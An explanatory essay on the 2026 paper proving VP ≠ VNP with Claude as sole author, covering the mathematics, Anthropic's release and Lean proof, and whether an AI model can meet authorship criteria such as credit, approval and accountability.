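# Claude as sole author of the VP ≠ VNP paper: credit and accountability for a proof written by AI

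## The paper, its theorem and its byline

"VP ≠ VNP over every field" is a 70-page mathematics paper that the AI company Anthropic released on 23 November 2026. It proves a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Lance Fortnow, who works in computational complexity, called it the field's most important result of the year, at least "for now", in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The paper's byline names only Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models.

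Readers of mathematics expect a paper's author to be a particular person who found the argument or helped to find it, understands it well enough to explain it, will answer for any mistakes and deserves the credit. A human author usually meets all these expectations, so mathematicians have seldom had to ask which of them authorship requires. They have to ask now that Claude is named as the author of this paper, and answering requires some knowledge of what the paper proves and how Anthropic published it.

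### The determinant and the permanent

The theorem is about two ways of turning a square table of numbers, called a matrix, into a single number. Both start the same way. Pick one entry from each row without using any column twice, multiply the chosen entries together, and repeat for every possible choice. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign, according to a fixed rule. A 2-by-2 matrix with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second allows only two choices, so

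determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) gives the example of a 2×2 matrix with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. The determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2 and the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10.

The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute than the permanent. An n-by-n matrix has n! products (n × (n−1) × … × 1), far too many to write out even for modest n. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, computes the determinant without listing them, in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Naru News gives rough counts of the work, leaving out constant factors; the last column uses Ryser's formula, a well-known method for the permanent.

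| Matrix | Products in the full sum | Determinant, about n^4 steps | Permanent, about n^2 × 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 3,628,800 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 by 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 160,000 | 420 million |
| 30 by 30 | a 33-digit number | 810,000 | 970 billion |

Valiant had already found one sign that the permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant. When every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent counts the ways to pair each row with a different column using only cells that contain a 1. Valiant showed that counting these pairings is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in a very large class. The result surprised people because finding out whether any such pairing exists is easy, as *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) recounts. In a related 1979 conference paper, Valiant moved the question from computers to algebra, hoping that the determinant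 and the permanent would be easier to tell apart there.

### VP, VNP and the lower bound

In the algebraic setting, an arithmetic circuit starts from variables and constants, uses only addition and multiplication, and can reuse any intermediate result. Its size is roughly the number of operations. A family of polynomials has one polynomial for each n, such as the determinant of an n-by-n matrix. The family belongs to VP if it has circuits whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and if the number of variables and the degree also stay within such a power. Gaussian elimination uses division, which these circuits lack, but Berkowitz's algorithm avoids division and shows that the determinant is in VP.

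VNP contains the families that one can write as a sum of VP polynomials over exponentially many cases:

f_n(x) = Σ g_n(x, e), with e running over all strings of m zeros and ones

Here g_n comes from VP, m is at most a fixed power of n, and the sum can have 2^m terms. For the 2-by-2 permanent, e runs over the 16 subsets of the four cells, and g is the product of the entries in the subset if the subset has exactly one cell in each row and column, and 0 otherwise. Fourteen of the terms are 0, and the other two are ad and bc.

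Every family in VP is also in VNP, and Valiant's conjecture is that the reverse fails. It comes down to the permanent, because Valiant proved that, with one exception described below, small circuits for the permanent would yield small circuits for everything in VNP. The new paper rules them out. It proves that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs arithmetic circuits of size

2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

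The symbol Ω means "at least some positive constant times", for all large enough n. If we call the constant c and take logarithms to base 2, the bound equals n raised to the power c × (log n)^(1/3). That exponent grows slowly but without limit, so the bound eventually overtakes every fixed power of n. If c were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the bound would pass n^2 at n = 256 and n^3 at about n = 134 million. The permanent may well be much harder than this. The best known method, as Aaronson (2026) points out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, takes about 2^n operations, far more than the proven minimum.

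The theorem also settles an older form of the question, whether one can rewrite a permanent as a determinant. For a 2-by-2 matrix, changing b to −b turns the determinant, ad − bc, into the permanent, ad + bc. Larger permanents need larger determinants, and the new bound implies that the determinant's size must grow faster than any power of n. Mathematicians had spent years on this version through a programme called Geometric Complexity Theory, which uses advanced tools from geometry and algebra. The proof in Anthropic's paper uses almost none of them. According to Fortnow, it splits the problem into two cases with a variant of a tool due to Volker Strassen, then handles one with an argument about matrix rank and the other with diagonalization, the old technique of constructing an object that differs from every item on a list.

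### Why "every field", and why P versus NP stays open

A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The fractions and the real numbers are both fields. The smallest field has only the elements 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Fields in which 1 + 1 = 0 are said to have characteristic 2, and in them adding a number is the same as subtracting it. The minus signs in the determinant then make no difference, so ad − bc equals ad + bc. Aaronson notes that the permanent is therefore the same as the determinant, which makes it easy to compute. (In the numerical example, −2 and 10 are both even, so both become 0.) We can therefore learn nothing useful about VP and VNP in characteristic 2 from a theorem about the permanent.

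To cover those fields, the paper needs another polynomial in VNP, the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of a matrix is the label on a road from town i to town j. For each round trip that visits every town exactly once, the polynomial multiplies the labels along the route, and then it adds up these products. The permanent of a 3-by-3 matrix has six products, but only two of them describe a round trip through all three towns. The other four include at least one road from a town back to itself. Unlike the permanent, the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial doesn't equal the determinant in characteristic 2, and the paper proves the same lower bound for it over every field, hence the title. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, adds that the bounds hold even for circuits that only approximate the polynomials.

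The result does not settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, and many researchers saw separating them as a step towards separating P and NP. But an arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial using only addition and multiplication, whereas an ordinary computer can manipulate strings of zeros and ones in any way and may find shortcuts that no arithmetic circuit can use. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* summarised the result on 3 December as the impossibility of computing the permanent in polynomial time, which is right for arithmetic circuits but remains an open question for ordinary computers. Computational Complexity describes P versus NP as still far out of reach. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP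 rose from 95% to 96%.

### What Anthropic released

Anthropic put the paper on GitHub, in the vp-vnp folder of its formal-math repository. The folder also contains a README and a second version of the proof in Lean. Another copy of the paper is on the site Hexagon. OpenAI released its own proof of the conjecture later on the day Anthropic posted the paper to GitHub.

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before journal review or without it. Mathematicians have relied on preprints for decades because review can take a year or more and colleagues want to read the work sooner. A preprint carries no endorsement from an editor or referee, so readers have to judge it by its argument. Until they have worked through the argument, they often rely on the reputation of the people who signed it.

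Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. A proof written for people skips steps the reader will find obvious. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires even the trivial steps, and that rewriting a proof this way is the hard part for humans. The Lean version of the VP ≠ VNP proof fills 324 files and about 73,000 lines. Antipov (2026) reports in *VP ≠ VNP. Искусственный интеллект Claude претендует на решение 47-летней математической загадки*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that it passed Lean's own check and another by nanoda, an independently developed checking program. Aaronson considers this level of certainty well above what journals normally require, although a computer can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the printed theorem.

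Anthropic is the only source for who did what, and its account is in the README. Faisal reports from it that an internal research model of Claude, which the company has not released, discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced the Lean proof, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. According to Antipov, the company did not disclose which version of Claude this was, how long it ran or how much computing power it used. Neither Faisal nor Antipov says who chose the problem, what instructions the model received or who decided that the paper was ready to publish. Those details would matter a good deal in judging how much of the work was Claude's alone.

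According to the README, no human mathematician had checked the proof, and only AI readers had judged whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. Researchers who improved the presentation must have read at least some of the text, but Anthropic doesn't say that they verified the argument line by line. This doesn't make the theorem any less proved, but it's unclear from the README whether any person could have defended the paper in front of an audience on the day of release.

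Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. It came with some 17 million lines of Lean, and the teams behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the formal statement and the proof within a day, according to 自由時報's *Claude再挑戰數學界47年難題宣稱證明 VP≠VNP，但尚待學界驗證* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times. That proof had a named human attached to it and prompt outside confirmation, whereas the VP ≠ VNP paper more closely resembles an earlier one in the same repository, an October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes that paper's description of its Lean proof as "written by AI models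 and reviewed by other instances of the same models".

Anthropic publishes the VP ≠ VNP files as a research artifact and does not maintain the repository or accept contributions to it. On GitHub, outsiders who spot a mistake usually propose a correction that the owner can merge. A mathematician who noticed a gap in the exposition or a missing citation in this paper would have to find another way to get it fixed, and the byline lists no person to contact.

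### What the byline says, and what Anthropic has said about it

Mathematicians usually list authors in alphabetical order, so a byline shows who shares the paper but not who had the key idea or who tidied up a lemma. In many laboratory sciences, by contrast, the person who did most of the work comes first and the head of the group last. Mathematicians use the acknowledgements to thank people who helped in smaller ways, such as by suggesting a reference or reading a draft. The convention works because the people involved can decide among themselves who belongs on the list, and can object if they disagree.

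A single name is much less ambiguous, because it means that nobody else did enough to count as an author. Antipov describes Claude as the only listed author of this paper, and Faisal writes that the paper credits Claude entirely. This implies that the Anthropic researchers who worked on the presentation are not authors.

Anthropic does not appear to have explained why it named Claude alone and left out both its staff and itself. The reports and blog posts that followed the release, from Antipov's and Faisal's on 24 November to Quanta Magazine's on 3 December, include no statement from the company about the choice and mention no later change to the byline or the README. The README's account suggests an obvious reason, that the model did the mathematics and the writing. That is a guess, and a company might have other motives for putting its product's name on a famous theorem.

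## What the name "Claude" refers to

A human author's name refers to one person. That person is the same from the first idea to publication, and a reader who gets stuck on a lemma can usually email them. The name "Claude", by contrast, can refer to a family of commercial products, one trained model, a single run of that model, or a whole system of agents and tools.

### Four things called Claude

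Most people know Claude as a product. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 16 active Claude models, under names such as Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Two product names can also refer to the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), this is true of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas organisations have to apply for Mythos. If the byline means the whole family, it doesn't identify which model wrote the proof, just as the signature "Bernoulli" wouldn't identify which of several famous mathematicians with that surname wrote a paper.

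"Claude" could instead mean one set of weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds to text. This is the closest an AI model comes to being a particular individual. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each model ID, such as claude-opus-5, belongs to one fixed set of weights and that any update gets a new ID. The software around the model can still change, which occasionally alters its behaviour slightly. An ID in the byline would have identified the model, but an internal research model may not have a public ID.

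A model's weights produce output only when somebody runs them. Each run starts from particular instructions, and the same weights can succeed on one run and fail on the next, partly because a model generates text with some randomness. One run, or a series of runs, produced the proof of VP ≠ VNP, and other runs may have failed.

Hard projects also tend to need many copies of a model, each working as a separate agent, and software to coordinate them. Anthropic reported that Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, adds that two of its members, Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen, worked with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha to build the platform that made this possible. The platform, Prove2Me, arranges mathematical statements in a tree, tracks which theorems depend on which, and splits a project into "missions" that people and AI agents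 can work on in parallel. The name in "Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem" therefore also refers to a lot of other people's software.

Of these four, the system best fits the idea that an author is whoever found the argument, since it includes everything the search relied on except the people. But it existed in that form only during the run. The weights remain, but nobody outside Anthropic can use them. Readers can use the commercial products, and as far as Anthropic has disclosed, none of those wrote the paper.

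### Sixty agents and one name

Anthropic published much more about an August 2026 result on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) are connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which supersedes this bound.

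The work began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were copies of Claude with their own tasks. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and tested their ideas numerically against known zeros. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself". The successful argument combined a line of research that goes back to Hugh Montgomery in 1973 with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

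In a footnote, Anthropic divides the 60 subagents by role. The last column below is an estimate of how mathematicians would treat people who did the same jobs.

| Subagents | What they did | If they were people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Developed the key mathematical ideas | Authors |
| 13 | Contributed ideas to those two | Authors or acknowledgements, depending on the ideas |
| 30 | Tried to develop new ideas, without success | Probably not mentioned |
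| 13 | Checked whether the arguments were correct | Acknowledgements |
| 2 | Helped to write the first version of the paper | Borderline |

On this estimate, a human version of the paper would have between two and 17 authors. The number depends largely on what the 13 contributors supplied. A colleague who suggests a promising direction is usually just thanked, while one who supplies a missing step may well become a co-author, and Anthropic doesn't say which of these the subagents did. It's also unclear whether the two drafters would count as authors. Writing up a proof often exposes gaps, and filling them is mathematical work, which gives a stronger claim to authorship than turning finished notes into readable prose. The Claude that coordinated the others had roughly the job of a thesis adviser, and advisers in pure mathematics often leave their names off their students' papers.

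The subagents may be more like one mathematician's lines of thought than like sixty people, though. A mathematician who follows 30 dead ends before having the right idea is still the author of the result, and nobody credits the individual thoughts. Anthropic doesn't specify whether all the subagents ran on the same weights. If they did, the two that developed the key ideas differed from the 30 that failed only in their instructions, what they came across during the run, and luck, so one name looks like a fair description.

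Counting Claude as one author makes the checking look weaker. Anthropic writes that the subagents "refereed one another's work", but a mathematician who rereads their own proof isn't refereeing it. If the 13 checkers were independent enough to count as referees, it's fair to ask why the paper has only one author. The single-author description seems more accurate, because copies of a model are likely to share blind spots. This didn't matter much in August, because two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied and validated the paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice. It matters more for the VP ≠ VNP paper, where only AI readers had compared the Lean statement with the printed theorem.

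### What Anthropic left out in November

Readers of the VP ≠ VNP paper have very little of this information. *Claude zmierzył się z matematycznym problemem sprzed 47 lat* (Kowal, 2026), a report on the Polish technology site Chip, names the author as an internal Claude research model, which is more specific than the byline. Press accounts of the release do not give the version, running time, computing cost, prompts or number of agents.

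The August post had no version number either, but it did make it possible to estimate the cost. Claude produced 31 million output tokens, the short chunks of text in which AI companies measure usage. At the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, those tokens would cost $1,240, not counting the text the model had to read. This is only a rough estimate because the research version had no public price.

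Anthropic has disclosed more about other work. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that when the company announced new cryptographic weaknesses in July, it named the model as Mythos Preview, said it had spent $100,000 on tokens, and quoted from the prompts. Willison was comparing this with ten mathematical results that OpenAI obtained using "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" for less than $2,000 each. OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on and failed to solve, but it showed that a company can identify an unreleased model without revealing much.

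The phrase "internal research model" can leave it unclear which Claude model did the work. One example is a physics preprint dated 7 November, which contains a calculation that bears on whether a phase transition connected with black holes happens in one abrupt step or two gradual ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026), the preprint identifies the system that did the calculation only as an internal Claude research model, while Anthropic separately credited Fable 5.2. The likely reason is that the model had no public name at the time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two days later, on 9 November, and wrote in its announcement that the new models had solved two black-hole problems during prerelease testing. The naming still varied after the release. The web page for Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics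 of black holes* (2026) has "Claude Fable 5.2" in its title and just "Claude" in its heading.

The model that wrote the VP ≠ VNP paper may also be an early version of a product that Anthropic later sells. Readers could then at least question a closely related model, but they would need Anthropic to tell them which product it was.

### Is a model name precise enough?

The name "Claude" alone is probably enough for someone reading the proof. It tells readers that the argument came from an AI model and which company built it. An experimental paper has to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, because the result depends on the procedure, but a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, no matter what produced it. Mathematicians have never expected an author to list the ideas that failed or say how long the successful one took. Human names are also inexact, since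 a person's knowledge changes between papers while the name stays the same.

Mathematicians use an author's name to see where an argument came from, but also to know whom to ask about it. They might ask why a definition takes the form it does, whether the method could work on another problem, or whether a step they can't follow is a mistake. Nobody outside Anthropic can ask this model. They could ask Fable 5.2 about the paper, and it might give a good answer, but it would answer as another reader. Even the model that found the proof would not remember finding it, because a model starts each session with no memory of earlier ones unless somebody supplies a record.

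In August, Anthropic published detailed transcripts and Claude's explanation of how it reached the result, both linked from a later version of the post. On 13 August, three days after the announcement, Anthropic also replaced the paper with a version that Claude had revised to make the proof clearer and add historical context. The post now credits a mathematician named Aryan with earlier work on the techniques Claude used, a credit missing from the original. When a human author revises a preprint, readers assume that the same person wrote the first draft. Here it's unclear whether the same model did both, or whether the model that made the changes had access to the transcripts. The name "Claude" is equally correct in either case, so readers can't use it to determine which model did the work.

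Outsiders also can't repeat the work. They would need the prompts, the coordinating software and the model, and even then might get a different result. Anthropic has made repetition harder for its released models too. Developers could once make output more repeatable by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Anthropic removed this setting and two similar ones from the October 2026 version of its developer interface.

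A reader who only wants to know whether VP equals VNP can rely on the Lean proof and ignore the byline. But the name "Claude" is too vague for judging what Claude can do by itself, which requires knowing which model it was, what people told it and how many attempts it took. A version number would help only a little without the transcripts.

### Will this author still be around?

Papers in mathematics stay in use for a long time, and Valiant's conjecture waited 47 years for a proof. Claude might last as long, because *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in "significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. The model that proved VP ≠ VNP probably qualifies, though Anthropic doesn't define the phrase and a research model might see only limited use. If it does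 qualify, this author has an advantage over human ones, because stored weights don't age and Anthropic could in principle run the identical model decades from now.

Anthropic's promise to keep model weights doesn't guarantee that people can use them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi praised the promise but thought much more needed to be done, especially on access to past models. Requests to a model fail once Anthropic retires it, and the company lists the loss to researchers among the downsides of retirement. On 23 November, the day it released the VP ≠ VNP paper, Anthropic told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire in January. A week later it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ID carries a date only 14 months earlier.

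Anthropic has made one notable exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. It also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, which staff post. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise the same for every model.

Access can also end for reasons outside Anthropic's control. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, recounts that the US government forced the company to take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release, although the model is now active again. Users noticed that Fable 5 was gone, but the internal model that wrote the VP ≠ VNP paper could go out of use without the paper's readers hearing about it, because Anthropic's rule of giving at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model covers only publicly released models.

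## Contribution: whether doing the work makes Claude the author

The simplest reason for naming Claude as the author is that Claude did the work. Anthropic hasn't given this reason publicly, but OpenAI has, for the ten results it obtained with its Astra model. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on Silicon Reckoner, a blog critical of the AI industry, quotes OpenAI's view that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent "both the system's contribution and the nature of genuine human intellectual work". OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness, but the company attributed the mathematical arguments to its system.

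Applied to Anthropic's paper, the argument goes like this:

1. A byline records who made the substantial intellectual contribution to a paper.
2. Claude found the proof and wrote the paper.
3. No human did comparable work on it.
4. A human name in the byline would therefore be false, and an empty byline would mislead readers about where the proof came from.
5. So the byline should name Claude.

Claude's share of the work is fairly easy to establish if Anthropic's account is accurate. It's harder to show that doing the work is enough to make Claude the author. If authorship also requires something else, Claude could have had every idea in the paper and still not be its author.

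### What a byline records

Bylines leave out much of the work that goes into research. Pedersen and Holcombe (2026), in *Science runs on invisible labour—and thank-yous aren’t enough*, describe a university employee with a PhD who maintains brain imaging equipment and whose advice on experimental design improves the projects of everyone who uses it. The employee may get a line in the acknowledgements, but these don't appear in the databases that managers and funders consult. The Anthropic staff who built and ran the model may be in a similar position, so their absence from the byline doesn't prove that they did nothing important.

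But Pedersen and Holcombe want to correct this, and publishers also expect bylines to match the work. Silicon Reckoner quotes the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society that publishes many computer science journals. Under that policy, everyone who meets the ACM's authorship criteria should be in the byline. The ACM forbids gift authorship, which means naming someone who didn't earn it, and ghost authorship, which means leaving out someone who did.

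But besides a substantial contribution, the ACM requires an author to be an identifiable human being and to take full responsibility for the work. Contribution is therefore necessary for authorship but not sufficient, while the argument for Claude's byline depends on it being sufficient. The difference rarely matters for human authors, because a person who finds a proof can normally take responsibility for it too.

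No fact about the word "author" settles which version is right. The blog Silicon Reckoner makes a similar point about the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics. The blog supports the declaration but regards its affirmation of "the humanity of authorship" as a political position that can't be deduced from a universal concept of the author. One reason for taking that position, given by a reader in a comment under the post, is that credit for a publication's good points should go to whoever will take the blame for its bad ones.

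### Who did what on this paper

Many journals ask researchers to describe their contributions with CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a standard list of 14 roles. The list doesn't define which roles make someone an author, but it's useful for finding out what people know about the VP ≠ VNP paper. The last column below follows Anthropic's account as Faisal reports it, with estimates where the account has gaps.

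| Role | What it covers | Who did it here |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and research goals | Claude for the ideas in the proof; not known who chose the problem |
| Methodology | Designing the approach | Claude |
| Formal analysis | Applying mathematical or other formal techniques | Claude |
| Investigation | Carrying out the research | Claude |
| Software | Writing and testing code | Claude for the Lean proof; presumably Anthropic's staff for the tools around the model |
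| Validation | Checking the results | Lean, a second checking program and AI readers |
| Data curation | Organising and maintaining research data | Probably not needed |
| Visualization | Preparing figures and displays | Not known, and probably minor |
| Resources | Supplying materials and computing power | Anthropic |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining the money | Anthropic |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work | Not known |
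| Supervision | Overseeing and leading the work | Not known |
| Writing: original draft | Writing the first version | Claude |
| Writing: review and editing | Commenting on and revising the text | Anthropic's researchers, possibly with Claude |

Claude filled all or part of six roles, which in pure mathematics make up most of what counts toward authorship. The company's main roles, paying for the work and supplying the computers, resemble those of a university, which doesn't become an author by employing the person who wrote the paper. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the byline reads "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC", which looks like an author followed by an affiliation.

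The contribution was also large by any ordinary standard. For more than forty years, as 凤凰网 explains, nobody had proved that computing the permanent of an m-by-m matrix takes more than about m² × log m operations. That is barely more than looking at each of the m² entries once. Ignoring constant factors, a matrix with a thousand rows would need about 10 million operations for its million entries. Claude's bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of m. If a human had proved it, nobody would question that they were the paper's author.

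### Did any human do comparable work?

The unknown entries in the table matter most here. If a mathematician at Anthropic had spent months steering the model away from dead ends and towards the right tools, that person would have a good claim to be a co-author, even if Claude wrote every line.

*No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) summarises an article by Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes on how much human guidance such projects received. Levent Alpöge used his own expertise to guide Claude repeatedly over several months on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Alpöge put his name to the Riemann proof, so the lack of a human name on the VP ≠ VNP paper suggests that nobody steered that project to the same extent. This evidence is only indirect, and Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing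 the prompts.

The researchers who improved the presentation might also have done more than that phrase implies. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, argues that such work can be real mathematics. Trombetti counts it as an intellectual contribution in its own right when a mathematician turns fifty pages from an AI model into a clear five-page argument that others can reuse, or finds a gap and repairs it.

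Anthropic's researchers probably didn't shorten the proof much or fill a gap in it. The paper is still 70 pages long, and the README's statement that no human mathematician had checked the proof would be odd if one of the researchers had found and filled a gap. They could have reordered sections or rewritten the introduction without following every step of the proof.

Earlier mathematicians, including Volker Strassen, also contributed. This doesn't count against Claude, because human authors also build on other people's ideas and cite them. But a model may use an idea without any record of where it came from. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, compares a model that might reproduce something from its training data to a mathematician who hears an idea in conversation, forgets the conversation and later "independently" rediscovers the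 idea. If that had happened with a key step of the VP ≠ VNP proof, a human would have done comparable work after all, but nobody appears to have suggested that it did.

### The ICMJE criteria

The best-known written definition of an author comes from medicine. In 2013 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) adopted a set of four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

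1. Substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work, or to the acquisition, analysis or interpretation of its data.
2. Drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Final approval of the version to be published.
4. Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

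Claude clearly meets the requirements on contribution and drafting, even though the reference to data fits a proof rather awkwardly.

Final approval is less clear. Claude could produce a sentence approving the paper, but an author's approval matters because the author can refuse and stop publication. The press accounts of the README don't indicate that anyone asked Claude for approval, or that a refusal would have had any effect. Anthropic could have given Claude that power by showing it the final draft and promising to respect its answer. The ICMJE warns against excluding contributors by denying them the chance to draft or approve a paper, so a human who had done Claude's work would have been entitled to see the final version. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, Claude didn't meet this criterion, though a model could meet it.

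Accountability is a more basic obstacle to authorship. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI research agents don't qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions.

Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, could approve the paper and agree to answer for it, and their editing might count as critical review. But improving the presentation of a finished proof isn't a substantial contribution to its conception. Nobody therefore meets all four criteria, and the paper has no author by the ICMJE's definition. The committee wanted to reserve authorship for people who deserve credit and can take responsibility, so its criteria don't work for a paper where one party deserves the credit and only another can take responsibility.

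This could mean that Claude isn't an author, or that the criteria need revising. Another commenter on Silicon Reckoner prefers to revise them, and would let an AI system be a co-author if a human takes responsibility for the whole paper. Claude still couldn't be the sole author under that proposal.

### Would any other byline mislead?

Putting a human's name on the paper would certainly have misled readers if that person had done only what Anthropic describes. Bill Gasarch considers such a case in *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. Alice, Bob and Carol work for a mathematics lab and use AI to solve an open problem. The AI does most of the work and produces a readable proof, but they play down its role because they expect this to bring in more grant money. Someone who only wants to read the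 proof may not care. A funder may well dislike the lie. Gasarch adds that the three were foolish to tell it, since people who can get such results out of AI are worth funding too.

Gasarch also considers the reverse case, in which an AI company hires Alice, Bob and Carol, they solve the problem themselves, and the company announces that its AI did it to attract attention and investment. The reader of the proof is again unaffected, but this time the investors are the victims. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. But a company that sells Claude gains from any credit given to Claude, and outsiders can't check how the work was divided. Self-interest can therefore lead an AI company's employees to claim too little credit for themselves, whereas it usually leads human authors to claim too much.

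Anthropic could have left the author line blank and explained on the first page that Claude found the proof and wrote the paper, and readers would have learned exactly what they learn now. Claude's contribution is a good reason to tell them what Claude did, but justifying Claude's place in the byline takes a further argument.

One such argument comes from the brain imaging case. Databases and citations reproduce the byline but not the explanations. A reader who finds the theorem in another paper's references ten years from now will see the author's name and probably nothing else. This is a practical reason for naming Claude, and it would be weaker if citations had another way to show where a proof came from.

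### Colleague, tool or paper mill

Mathematicians were already arguing about AI and authorship in the months before Anthropic's paper came out. The four views below date from August to October 2026, so none is a reaction to this byline, and applying them to it is an inference.

Max Lieblich, of the University of Washington, would treat contributions from AI like contributions from people, with coauthorship when the AI's contribution is substantive and an acknowledgement when it merely assists. According to the summary in Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, the essay "On disclosure and shame" argues that a norm requiring mathematicians to disclose their use of AI implies that they have something to be ashamed of.

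This view fits Anthropic's byline best. If one person had found and written the proof while colleagues tidied up the text, the byline would name only that person, and by the same rule it names only Claude. But mathematicians also expect an author to approve the final draft and answer questions about it, and a sole author has no co-author who could do this instead.

Qi Guo, of Renmin University of China, regards AI as a tool. In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Guo would evaluate a paper as human research by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and giving credit for what remains. That could be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, the organisation of a theory or the acceptance of responsibility. A mathematician who spends a month proving a lemma by hand would get no credit for it if a standard tool could also have proved it.

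Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries passengers a long way but doesn't choose where they go. The problem that the VP ≠ VNP paper addresses was already known, because Valiant posed it in 1979. Guo's test doesn't strictly apply to Claude, because an unreleased model isn't a standard tool. If one treats Claude as a tool anyway, almost no human contribution is left. The test measures only what people did, so it provides no way to credit the rest of the work.

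Guo refuses to treat AI as "a mathematical person", partly because of evidence from the game of Go. The best programs play better than any human, yet researchers have shown that weak opponents can beat them by exploiting persistent blind spots. This is good evidence that a program can excel at something without a robust understanding of it. It's less clear why this should matter for authorship, since a mathematician who proves one great theorem and is bad at everything else is still that theorem's author. Guo's more practical objection to bylines like this one is that a public disclosure should normally describe what the AI did, such as searching for counterexamples or drafting, and not advertise a particular product. "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC" names the product and its maker but doesn't describe what Claude did.

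Giovanni Mongardi takes a more drastic view, in response to a warning in *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). Existing paper mills sell fake research to scientists who want publications. Dolores-Cuenca imagines a company that uses AI to generate important mathematical questions in bulk and solve a small percentage of them, then sells the finished papers. These papers would be correct, and nothing in journals' review process would reveal that the person submitting one had bought it.

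Mongardi replied in a comment that nobody can claim authorship of "any result in a world where AI proves them" (quoted on the social network Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). Everyone condemns buying a finished paper, even if the buyer then learns its content and rewrites it. Some people accept asking an AI model a known question, understanding the answer and writing it up. Mongardi considers the two impossible to tell apart.

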